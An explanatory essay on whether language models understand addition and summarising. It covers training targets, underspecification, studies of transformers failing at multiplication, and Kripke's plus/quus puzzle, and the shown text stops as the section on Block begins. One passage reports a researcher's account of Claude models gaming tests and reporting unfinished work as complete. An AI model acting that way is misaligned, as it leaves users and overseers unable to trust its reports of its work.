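# Do AI systems understand arithmetic and summarising, or only approximate the right outputs?

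## What does it mean to understand addition or summarising?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train one by adjusting billions of numbers in a network until it predicts a very large body of writing well. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them to answer questions, write code, add figures and summarise documents. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists still disagree about whether the models understand any of these tasks or only produce what someone who understood them would write.

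Two small tasks illustrate the disagreement. The first is to add 478 and 356, and a current model immediately gives the correct answer, 834. The second is to summarise this notice for someone who takes the bus: "The bridge on Mill Road will close to traffic on Monday. The council expects the repairs to take six weeks. Buses will go by Station Road, and the footpath will stay open. The bridge dates from 1891." A model will write something like "Mill Road bridge closes on Monday, probably for six weeks, and buses will run along Station Road instead." Both answers are correct, and the dispute is about how the model produces them.

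Sceptics hold that a model's right answer is only a likely string of text. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that a model that gets a syllogism right has predicted a sequence whose structure is common in its training data, without applying a rule. Its evidence is that performance drops sharply when researchers swap familiar names for invented ones. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that findings from inside the models have made this view hard to defend. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that such systems often do understand, but that their understanding ties things together only weakly. *Semantic Deception* (2025) treats five-digit sums as simple for leading models, and cites some earlier results that point to a general skill at addition and others that point to something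 closer to a lookup table. The disagreement is therefore partly about facts and partly about what "understand" means, and the facts are hard to interpret until that meaning is clearer.

### How developers make a language model

A language model receives text as numbers rather than letters. A separate program first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or runs of digits, and replaces each token with a number. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with 359, 71 and 66291. The program treats numerals the same way, so the model gets an identifier for "478", or for pieces of it, and nothing in the identifier indicates that the 4 stands for four hundreds.

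The network turns each identifier into a vector, a list of numbers that can encode possible meanings, and revises that vector layer by layer using the text before it. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. After the last layer, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

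In the first and largest stage of training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make that token more likely. If "478 + 356 = 834" occurs in the training text, the network scores better by putting more probability on 834. The score doesn't depend on how the network arrived at that probability. A score that training improves in this way is called a training target.

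Later stages of training have other targets. Developers train the model on examples of instructions and good replies. Human raters judge its outputs, and further training makes the kind they prefer more frequent, usually with a second network, called a reward model, standing in for the raters. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, training can reward correct answers directly. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that these later stages change the same weights as the first stage did, so a finished chatbot is not a next-word predictor with a separate filter added.

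Models trained on checked answers typically write out intermediate steps before the answer, and these steps help them reach it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) explain in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that theoretical results show there are many sequential problems that a network of this type cannot solve in a single pass. Each token the model writes gives it another pass, in which it can read the earlier steps, much as paper helps a person with long division.

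A circuit is a set of parts inside a network that together carry out one computation. Keller and Eisenmann describe one that researchers traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model went from Dallas to Texas in one internal step and from Texas to Austin in another. This circuit formed during training, without anyone programming it.

### Three accounts of understanding

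Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements and scores 83% on a test. EQUATION computes the distance as half of g times the time squared, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It ignores air resistance and scores 76% on the same test. Anyone who equates understanding with the test score has to say that LOOK-UP understands falling better. Most people will not want to say that, and the accounts of understanding differ in how they explain why.

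On the first account, understanding is an ability that must extend to new cases. If both programs are given a time that is missing from the table, only EQUATION can produce an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) uses the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of an engine they have never seen and predict what will happen if one part changes. Similar what-if questions apply to the sum and the notice. If 473 replaces 478 in the sum, the answer becomes 829. The middle digit changes as well as the last, because there is no longer a carry from the ones column to the tens. In the notice's case, if the footpath closes too, a summary for pedestrians must change, but the one for bus passengers can stay as it was.

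On the second account, understanding means grasping how things are connected. For Jonathan Kvanvig, these are the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information. Stephen Grimm compares understanding to a moving map of dependences that lets whoever has it anticipate how a change at one point will shift the others. Henk de Regt adds that the feeling of having understood is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. According to the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, he and his colleagues are working on a possible benchmark for both humans and machines. Beckmann and Queloz apply the idea to neural networks and distinguish three grades of understanding. A model has a concept when one internal feature responds to many descriptions of the same thing. It grasps facts when it links such features correctly. It has principled understanding when it stops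 relying on separate memorised facts and uses one compact circuit that connects them.

This account also allows for degrees of understanding. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) discusses a child who has heard that faulty wiring caused a fire. The child knows the cause but cannot explain how faulty wiring starts fires. A pupil who carries the one because her teacher told her to is in much the same position, and it would be odd to say that she understands nothing about addition.

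Ability and grasp usually go together. Tests are finite, so a tester who credits a system with a general ability is always guessing a little, and examining the system's internal structure can make that guess more reliable. But internal structure that never affects the answers is worth little. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it.

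On some stricter accounts, understanding also requires that a system's words connect in the right way to the things they name, through the senses or through an intention to communicate. On others, it requires conscious experience. A model could then add every sum correctly and summarise every notice well without understanding any of them. Lin similarly grants current models "functional understanding" in bounded domains, meaning the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but denies them embodied, experiential understanding. These requirements seem rather remote from arithmetic.

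Accounts of understanding that require experience have little bearing on arithmetic. Chen and colleagues find the requirement most plausible when one person tries to understand another's grief, and carrying a one is not like that. No test of sums or summaries could show that a system met this requirement.

### What each task requires

Addition in the usual notation rests on place value. Each column is worth ten times the column to its right, so ten in one column can be carried as 1 to the next column on the left. Working from right to left, each column's total is the sum of its two digits and any carry. The last digit of the total goes in the answer, and if the total is ten or more, 1 is carried. The carry never exceeds 1 because the total is at most 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. For 478 + 356, the column totals from right to left are 14, 13 and 8, which gives 834. The order of the two numbers doesn't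 matter because the rule treats both digits in a column the same way. The rule is also the same for every column, so it works for numbers of any length.

A system need not use this particular procedure. Millière and Rathkopf argue that the test is whether its method is general, even if no human adds that way. Reciting the rule is not enough either. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) claims that language models explain procedures fluently but follow them unreliably, the opposite of the pupil who can carry digits without knowing why.

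A model can also meet one requirement without meeting another. *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2024) describes training a model on arithmetic with only seven elements, whose numerical values were not given in the inputs. With 3,000 training examples, the model got all of them right but did poorly on new tests of whether order matters. With between 10,000 and 20,000, its accuracy on those tests exceeded 99%. It had learned that order is irrelevant without learning to calculate. Conversely, *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites models that were good at ordinary sums but made mistakes when the two numbers were swapped.

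Philosophers have written less about texts than about engines and fires, so the criteria for summarising have to come from the task itself. A summary of the bridge notice must identify the main claim, which is the closure. It must keep proportion, so one that opened with the year 1891 would be true but useless. It must be faithful, meaning that it says nothing the source does not support. "The unsafe bridge will close" goes beyond the notice, and "will close for six weeks" states as fact what the council only expects. A summary must also suit the reader, since a pedestrian needs to know about the footpath and a bus passenger about Station Road. Kvanvig's connections matter too. The closure explains the diversion, while the age of the bridge explains nothing else in the notice, which is a good reason to leave it out.

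A sum has one right answer, while a summary has many acceptable ones, so "merely approximating the right output" means something different for each task. A procedure approximates addition if it gives right answers for some pairs of numbers and wrong answers for others, and the errors can be found with a calculator. If it made no errors, for numbers of any length, there would be little reason to say it only approximates addition, at least on the ability account. Summarising has no such set of right answers, so training has to use example summaries or people's ratings, which themselves only approximate good summarising. A model might satisfy those completely and still fail at the task, for instance if raters liked confident prose and did not check it against the source.

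Four words that critics often run together are easier to separate with sums:

- **Memorising** is having 478 + 356 = 834 in store and nothing for 478 + 357.
- **Approximation** is adding each column and dropping the carries. *Learning to Execute* (2014), an early study of networks that predict the output of programs, pointed out that this shortcut is perfectly correct whenever no carry arises. It gets 421 + 356 right and turns 478 + 356 into 724. With random digits, a single column produces no carry 55% of the time, so the shortcut would succeed on about 30% of two-digit pairs and about 5% of five-digit pairs.
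- **Imitation** is copying the look of the work, like a child who writes a small 1 above the tens column in every sum because the teacher's examples had one there.
- **Understanding**, on the first two accounts, is carrying exactly when a column reaches ten, in numbers longer than any met before, because ten ones make a ten.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does under particular test conditions. A student may pass an exam by cheating, or know the material but panic and fail. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the same distinction applies to models, so neither passing nor failing one test settles whether a model has a capacity. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers tend to forget that a model can have a capacity and still fail a test of it.

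Tests can understate what models are able to do. When researchers asked models which was better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", the answers were often less accurate than picking the sentence to which the model gave the higher probability. Having to answer a question made the task harder. In another comparison, people did better than models on complicated nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When the prompt included a few examples, models did as well as people or better.

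The distinction can also be used to excuse any failure. Lewis and Mitchell found that models got worse at letter puzzles when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general grasp of analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting, which models do badly without tools. Millière and Rathkopf propose that a failure should not count against a system if it comes from parts that do not contribute to the system's successes. That seems right, but applying this test requires knowing how the system works, which we can rarely learn from its answers alone.

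For addition, at least, there is a rough test, which is to compare a model's answers with and without written working. Few people could add two thirty-digit numbers in their heads, but they can do it on paper, so nobody concludes that they can't add. If a model gets such a sum wrong when it answers directly but right when it writes out the steps, the first failure was a limit on performance. If it also drops carries in the written steps, where it has access to every digit, there is reason to doubt its method.

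Using a calculator differs from working on paper because a chatbot that passes 478 + 356 to a calculator program will return 834 whether or not its network can add. Lin wants evaluators to judge the system as people use it, including its tools, which is sensible for someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot's figures. But evaluators have to turn the calculator off to find out whether the network has learned addition.

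## Why might training produce an approximation instead of understanding?

Training scores a language model's outputs and takes no account of how the network produced them. Critics who think that models only approximate addition or summarising usually start from this fact. Set out in full, their argument runs:

1. Training selects for outputs that score well.
2. Many internal procedures score equally well on the training cases.
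3. Training settles on whichever procedure it reaches first, which need not be the concept (a single grasp of the task that works across its different forms and in new cases).
4. So the model has probably learned a distorted version of the task, and this will show on unusual cases.

The weak step in this argument is the last one, which moves from saying that what a network learns need not be the concept to saying that it probably is not. Only evidence about what networks learn in practice could justify that move.

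### Two procedures with the same score

A network trained on four sums might learn ordinary addition, or it might learn to add each column and drop the carries.

| Sum | Ordinary addition | Dropping the carries |
|---|---|---|
| 21 + 34 | 55 | 55 |
| 42 + 17 | 59 | 59 |
| 53 + 26 | 79 | 79 |
| 60 + 38 | 98 | 98 |
| 27 + 35 (not in training) | 62 | 52 |

Developers call the quantity that training reduces the loss. For a network that predicts text, the loss on one case is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct continuation. The loss on the whole training set is the average over its n cases:

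L = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

This formula uses only the probabilities on the training cases. If both procedures give the right answer a probability of 99% on all four sums, both have a loss of about 0.01, even if one of them does badly on 27 + 35.

A training set of four sums without a single carry is unlikely. The chance that ten random pairs of numbers between 10 and 99 would all add without a carry is about one in 1.3 million, so ordinary data would expose this shortcut almost immediately. A procedure that fails only in rare cases is much harder to expose. For example, one that adds correctly unless a carry has to pass through three columns in a row, as in 2,758 + 7,245 = 10,003, would fail on about one in 300 random ten-digit sums. So the premise about equal scores is true, but how much it matters depends on how often the training data include cases where the rival procedures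 give different answers.

Machine-learning researchers call this problem underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) applies the term to any training process that can return many predictors with equally strong results on held-out data, meaning cases of the same kind kept back for testing. The paper found that such predictors behaved very differently in use, in fields including medical imaging, language processing and genomics, so held-out tests alone are not enough to tell them apart. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines underspecification by how many ways a model can fit the same data yet give different predictions on unfamiliar data.

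### Traces of the training target

If training selects for a score, a model's errors might reveal which score it was. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used this reasoning in *Embers of Autoregression* to predict that models trained to continue internet text would do better when the right answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

In one test, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had to decode messages by moving every letter back a fixed number of places. It got 51% right when the decoded message was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. GPT-4 also did worse on rare versions of a task than on common ones. A shift of 13 letters is over a hundred times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned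 from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but when it was 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The same happened with arithmetic. GPT-4 correctly gave 622.4 when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

GPT-4 is now several generations old. A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), repeated some of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained to write out reasoning before answering. o1 did much better than GPT-4 on rare versions of tasks. For example, it got 99.9% right when asked to form acronyms from the second letters of words instead of the first. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. The gap between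 common and rare versions also returned when the tasks got harder. For example, when all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

Both studies support the premise that the training target shapes what a model learns, but they are weaker evidence that the model lacks the method. A person who decodes a smudged message by the correct rule will also make fewer mistakes when the message makes sense, because they can guess the letters they can't read. A model could likewise have the rule, apply it imperfectly and fall back on likely text. The failure with 7/5 is harder to explain this way, because there was no sensible message to guess. Even there, a model might have had a general but unreliable way to multiply and a well-practised one for temperatures. o1's improvement on rare tasks is also what we would expect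 if changing the training target can bring a model closer to a general method.

More recent evidence concerns work that is hard to check. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, writes that in his experience Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often skipped parts of long and difficult tasks, reported them as finished and played down problems. In one case, Opus 4.5 was asked to convert a program to a different way of running. It added new versions of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without testing anything new. Greenblatt calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that it comes from how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training. If a grader cannot distinguish finished work from work that looks finished, both get the same reward,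 just as both procedures in the table get the same loss.

This is one user's account, and he says he uses the models in unusual ways and that some of his explanations are guesses. He also thought it about 70% likely that the problem would shrink greatly within a year. When he asked whether a model had completed all the instructions, it typically answered no at once. The information was available to the model but missing from its report, so the behaviour he describes is not quite a failure to understand.

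Greenblatt's account matters more for summarising than for arithmetic, because when the reward is based on raters' opinions, a poor summary can earn a high reward even on the training cases.

### A network that failed to learn multiplication

The best-known recent evidence for the argument comes from *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Chicago. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models, and the study examined why small ones fail to multiply two four-digit numbers.

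Multiplication is harder than addition because a digit of the answer can depend on many pairs of digits. In 12 × 34, the ones column is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so 0 goes in the answer and 1 is the carry. The hundreds column, including the carry, is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408. In general, each column's total is the sum of its digit products and the carry from the column to its right. The last digit of that total goes in the answer and the rest becomes the next carry. When both numbers have four digits, the ones digit of the answer depends on only one digit product, but the thousands digit depends on ten.

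Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer network from scratch on 80,800 multiplications, showing it only the questions and answers. It got less than 1% of new answers completely right, and a 12-layer network did no better. Yet the two-layer network predicted about 81% of individual digits correctly. It quickly learned the first digit of the answer and the last two, and later the third from the end, but it never learned the other four.

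The outer digits are easier because partial rules are enough for them. In 8,331 × 5,015 = 41,779,965, the final 5 comes from 1 × 5, and 8,000 × 5,000 suggests the leading 4. These rules are heuristics, which narrow down the answer but are not the full method. The researchers confirmed that the network lacked the rest of the method. When they changed one digit of a question, its predictions for the middle digits did not respond correctly. They also could not accurately recover the running totals from the network's internal activity.

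The network got only about 1% of answers right even on its training data, so its failure on new cases doesn't show that it had fitted the training data with the wrong procedure. It had stopped improving at a solution much worse than correct multiplication. Bai and colleagues call this a local optimum, meaning that small adjustments no longer help and the better solution is too far away for them to reach. The study is therefore good evidence that training can get stuck on what it reaches first. It doesn't illustrate the premise that an approximation can score as well as the correct method, because here the correct method would have scored far better.

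Two changes to the training fixed the problem. The first, called implicit chain of thought, started with training examples that included the written steps of the calculation. The researchers removed eight tokens of those steps in each round of training, until only the question and answer remained. A network with the same two layers, trained this way on the same problems, reached 100% accuracy on new ones. Its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer retrieved the results needed for each digit of the answer. The second change used no written steps. The researchers attached a simple readout to part of the network and penalised the network whenever the readout didn't match the correct running total. That network reached 99% accuracy.

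Two layers were enough for the transformer to learn multiplication, but it needed a training signal about the running totals. This is evidence against blaming the failure on transformers as such. It also gives the critics some support, because the researchers had to know the method before they could reward its steps. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the running-total fix is specific to multiplication.

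Popular accounts have overstated the result. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* states that even state-of-the-art systems fail at four-digit multiplication. The paper's examples are GPT-4 and Llama 3.2, which were no longer leading models, and it notes that newer commercial models that succeed may be using tools. It also cites earlier work in which a network with two billion adjustable numbers levelled off at 95% accuracy. That is not reliable, but it is far enough above 1% that comparing networks of 2 and 12 layers cannot show that size makes no difference.

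### The dispute over "just a next-token predictor"

Some critics argue that a language model can't understand anything because it is just a next-token predictor. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, reply that a simple target need not produce a simple system. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, so by the same reasoning people would be "just next-child producers", yet nobody concludes from this that people cannot add.

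The comparison is a joke with a serious point, and Hussain and colleagues acknowledge its limits. The world in which people evolved may have been richer than a collection of text, and competition for resources may have favoured abilities that word prediction does not favour. But they think prediction could still produce such abilities. People had reasons for writing most of the training text, so a model that captures those reasons should predict the text better. Similarly, a network that can add will predict what follows "478 + 356 =" even if that sum has never appeared before.

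Hussain and colleagues also point out that the label ignores the later stages of training, though next-token prediction still accounts for most of the data and computing.

This reply refutes the short argument but not the longer one. When the critics say that many procedures score equally well, they themselves assume something close to the reply's point that a target does not determine how a model meets it. So nobody can infer from the target alone whether a model has the concept or only an approximation. Hussain and colleagues say that this question remains open, and they exempt from their criticism research that finds particular weaknesses, including work by McCoy and colleagues.

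Researchers still disagreed about this in the summer of 2026. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati suggests, as a working hypothesis, that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which is closer to matching patterns than to reasoning. He thinks training on problems with checkable answers gives models more and more examples of what the steps look like, and that most of the time they probably don't learn the underlying algorithm. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects some of the evidence usually cited for such views. He attributes a well-known Apple result, in which reasoning models failed on harder puzzles, to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. OpenAI makes those models, and outsiders can't examine how they work, but critics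 who rely on the Apple result now need to repeat it on current models.

### When the general method is the cheapest

The concept of addition is short, which gives it an advantage that the critics' argument overlooks by treating it as one procedure among many. A table of every sum of two three-digit numbers needs 810,000 entries, while column addition needs only the hundred sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. A network with too little room for the table will score better if it finds something like column addition. Some small networks memorise their training sums first and move to a general method later.

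A very small network can add long numbers accurately. In a public challenge run by the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, entrants try to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 held-out sums. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex produced the first entries, which had 6,080 and 1,644 parameters (adjustable numbers), and later ones were far smaller. There are about 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so networks this small cannot be looking answers up. They might still fall short of full addition, because the procedure that fails when a carry passes through three columns would also reach 99% accuracy if the test sums were random. And the entrants were trying to make their networks small, whereas a large language model has room for many shortcuts alongside any general method.

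Zichao Wei's *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) reports that a network with 321 parameters learned to multiply binary numbers, which use only the digits 0 and 1. It trained for 15 seconds on numbers of two to six digits. It then got every tested product right for numbers of up to 4,096 digits, 683 times the longest length in training.

Zichao Wei uses this result to dispute the Chicago team's explanation. Bai and colleagues attribute the failure of ordinary training to the distance between the digits that have to interact. Wei argues that this distance comes from writing the problem as a line of text. Done on paper, long multiplication is a series of small steps between neighbouring digits, and a network that works on a suitable grid never needs to connect distant ones.

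However, the experiment's design supplies much of the method. Before the network starts, a program multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other and lays out the results in a grid, so all that remains is to line them up and add. The network can process only a cell and its immediate neighbours at a time, and it must apply the same rule everywhere. Each cell comes with a signal for whether its value is odd or even, which is most of what binary carrying requires. The software rounds every value to a whole number after each step, so small errors cannot build up. Training also supplies the correct next state of the grid at each step, not only the final product. The experiment shows that a general method can be the easiest thing to learn once someone who knows the method has removed most of the alternatives.

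Wei's comparisons with other designs support the critics. He gave the same grid and training to five other networks, including three transformers. According to the paper, all five predicted single steps perfectly in training but failed completely on longer numbers, where they had to repeat those steps. The perfect predictions are puzzling for one of the five, which looks at each cell in isolation and so could not know what was arriving from its neighbours. The result makes sense for the transformers, and it clearly shows that networks with equal training scores can perform differently on other problems. The random starting point also mattered. When Wei shrank his own design to 81 parameters, only three of ten starting points led to the correct rule, whereas all ten did with 321 parameters.

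### What "distorted" could mean

Calling a model's version of a task distorted compares it with a correct version. For addition, the comparison is easy because a calculator can show how many sums the model gets wrong. But the word can mislead even here. Adding without carrying is a separate operation with an exact definition, rather than an imprecise form of addition, and people use it on purpose to encipher messages by hand. It is a mistake only when someone has asked for the sum. For summaries, "distorted" means little until the critic says which requirement the model fails, such as faithfulness or proportion.

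The word could also describe how a network is organised inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares two networks that draw exactly the same picture of a skull. One came from an open-ended search, and its internal structure was close to what the paper calls a unified and factored representation. The other was conventionally trained to reproduce the image and had a disorganised internal structure, which the paper calls a "fractured entangled representation".

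In this sense a network could be distorted and never give a wrong answer. Whether that matters depends on what understanding means. If it is an ability, the distortion matters only when it causes failures in new cases. If it means grasping how things connect, the distortion may matter even without failures. The paper raises the possibility that such distortion also harms generalisation and later learning in large models, but its comparison of networks that each draw one picture cannot establish that. The critics infer errors on unusual cases from a distortion inside the model, but they need separate evidence for that link.

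### Marks and praise

Hussain and colleagues ask critics to hold people and models to the same standard, and schoolchildren are an obvious test. Children earn marks for right answers, which they can often reach in more than one way. A common mistake in subtraction is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column. This gives the right answer for 58 − 32, but for 52 − 38 it gives 26 instead of 14. A child whose homework never required borrowing could earn full marks this way.

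Yet most people who learned subtraction to get good marks can subtract. If the three premises were enough to make a distorted result probable, few people who went to school would understand arithmetic. The critics can answer that children get much more than marks. Children handle real objects before they see numerals, and a teacher reads their working, explains why ten ones make a ten and sets a new problem when they seem to have used a shortcut.

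That answer is good, but it shifts the argument from the fact that training rewards outputs to how little else the learner receives. The network that Bai and colleagues first trained received only questions and answers, and it failed. When they also corrected its running totals, much as a teacher corrects working, the same small design succeeded. Large language models fall in between. Their training text includes worked sums and textbook explanations along with bare answers, but later training may reward only the final result. They have no counters to handle, and no teacher watches for the shortcuts they have picked up. The critics' argument would apply as strongly to a child given nothing but ticks on sums without carries as it does to the network in the table.

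## Can correct answers alone show that a rule has been understood?

One sum with a carry is enough to show that a pupil has been dropping carries. But in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke described a rival to addition that none of a person's past answers could rule out. He presented this as a problem from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, though many philosophers think he misread Wittgenstein.

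### Plus and quus

Suppose a woman has added many pairs of numbers, all of them below 57. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5. By "plus", he claims, she has always meant a different operation, which Kripke calls quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All her past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. Even if she had added larger numbers, the sceptic could move the threshold above the largest of them.

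Kripke's sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but denies that the speaker meant addition by "plus". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that he grants her a perfect memory and faultless calculation, and lets her cite any fact about her behaviour or her mind. He then asks which of these facts makes it true that she meant addition, so his challenge goes beyond whether she can be certain of what she meant.

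She might reply that she learned a procedure: count out 68 marbles, count out 57 more, push the heaps together and count them all. The sceptic answers that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which agrees with counting except when one of the combined heaps has 57 or more marbles. He can reinterpret the column method the same way, since she has also used the words in the instructions for carrying only a finite number of times.

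Kripke considers about ten candidate facts. His sceptic rejects each one and concludes that there is "no such thing as meaning anything by any word". Kripke thought this conclusion intolerable. It is also self-defeating, because if it were true, the sceptic's own words would mean nothing.

### Dispositions, simplicity and the community

One reply is that the woman meant addition because she was disposed to give sums. She was disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Unlike her past answers, her disposition covers cases she has never met.

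Kripke objects that her dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are too long for her to read in a lifetime, so her dispositions also fit "skaddition", which agrees with addition for every pair she could handle and gives 5 for every other pair. Her defender may say that she would give the right sum if she had a bigger brain and a longer life. But nobody knows what a person changed that much would say, and Kripke suggests that she might go mad.

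A second objection is that dispositions can't account for mistakes. If someone is disposed to answer 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7, we would say that he is trying to add and keeps making the same error. But if what he means is whatever he is disposed to answer, his answers are all correct and he is doing some other operation. Kripke thought that most of the trouble with dispositions was that they describe what people will say and leave out what they ought to say.

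Another reply is that addition seems the better guess because it is simpler than quus, which is addition with an arbitrary exception. Kripke answers that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic denies that there is any such fact. This seems right as an answer to the sceptic, but simplicity is still useful to someone who only wants to predict the woman's next answer. Most people who test a language model likewise only want to predict its next answers.

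Kripke, in a solution he attributes to Wittgenstein, gives up the search for a fact about what the individual means. On his view, we may say that someone means addition by "plus" if her answers agree with ours often enough. If a customer hands a grocer a slip that reads "five red apples" and the grocer counts out five, their agreement is enough to justify saying that both mean five. A person isolated from birth would have nobody to disagree with, so any answer that seemed right to him would count as right.

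The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that a community is finite too. Together we have added only so many numbers, and our shared dispositions fit both addition and skaddition. If whatever seems right to a lone person is right, then the same is true of a community. This objection is strong against anyone who expects the community to supply the missing fact, but weaker against Kripke, who says only that agreement entitles us to talk as we do.

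### A model trained on finitely many sums

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the puzzle to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*. Training sets and tests are both finite lists of past uses. The researchers conclude that high accuracy on new sums, even longer ones, does not by itself establish that a model has learned the rule.

The researchers also trained several small open models on sums up to a certain length and then tested them on longer ones. Lucie-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, was trained on numbers of up to 30 digits and got 98.6% of new sums in that range right. It got 13.6% right when the numbers were one or two digits longer, and about 2% when they were three or four digits longer. Extra training signals about the numbers raised the last figure only to about 8%. Another model, Qwen3-0.6B, was trained on numbers of up to 20 digits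 and improved more when the researchers labelled each digit with its column. Its accuracy on numbers three or four digits longer rose from zero to 34%.

A model that correctly adds numbers of up to 30 digits but fails on longer ones looks like someone who has learned quus with a higher threshold. But a few ordinary tests exposed this failure, whereas Kripke's puzzle is about rival rules that fit all the answers so far. Even without Kripke's argument, the failure is good evidence that these networks lacked a general and reliable method. A model that got every longer sum right would still face the sceptic's challenge, as every person does. Barman and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests do not fully separate applying the rule from representing longer numerals.

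In another experiment, they gave the larger Qwen3-32B an explicit rule for adding column by column and asked it to write out every step. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but all the steps were correct in only 24 of those 90. In the other 66, it may have added by some other method and written steps that did not match it. So a right answer is poor evidence that a model followed a particular rule, though these 66 answers are no evidence that it can't add.

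The reply from dispositions fits a network better than a person in one respect, because a network's weights stay fixed after training and so settle what probabilities it will give after any text it can take in. But these dispositions are also finite, since a model can only read so much text at once. The reply also still has to explain what counts as a mistake. The blog post *Kripke Contra Computationalism* (2012) recounts Kripke's point that whether a machine's output is a malfunction depends on which program it is running. For a pocket calculator, the designers' plans settle this for practical purposes. Nobody wrote an addition program into a language model, so there are no plans to consult when it fails to carry a digit. Its answer is wrong because the user asked for a sum, in a notation whose meaning other people had already fixed.

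By Kripke's own standard, a model whose answers agree with ours often enough would seem to count as meaning addition. Some followers of Wittgenstein would ask for more than agreement. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) locates meaning in practices that people share and sustain, but accepts that Wittgenstein's argument against a private language does not by itself refute language models. Barman and colleagues point out that other people keep correcting a human speaker, while a model under test is only compared with a fixed list of past judgments. This is true of benchmarks but less true of a chatbot in daily use, because users object to its mistakes and developers may train those mistakes out of the next version.

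The puzzle therefore can't count against machines in particular. If a model can't have grasped addition because it has met only finitely many sums, then neither can any person. Looking inside the network wouldn't satisfy the sceptic either, since he has already let the woman cite any fact about herself and would reinterpret a circuit as readily as a marble-counting rule. But people who ask whether a model can add usually just want to know which procedure it uses and where that procedure will fail, and ordinary evidence can help answer both questions.

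Teachers routinely accept correct answers as evidence that a child understands a rule. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, a post by a philosophy teacher, points out that nobody asks nine-year-olds to multiply six-digit numbers by eight-digit ones. A child passes by multiplying four-digit numbers perfectly, which OpenAI's o1-mini could also do. But the same mark is weaker evidence about what a network will do next. Teachers have watched many thousands of children and know roughly what those who pass go on to do, whereas networks are newer and their failures are less familiar. This gap in our knowledge should shrink with experience.

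### Block's machine

Like Kripke, the philosopher Ned Block kept the answers fixed, but he varied the machinery that produces them rather than the rule behind them. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. That view grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

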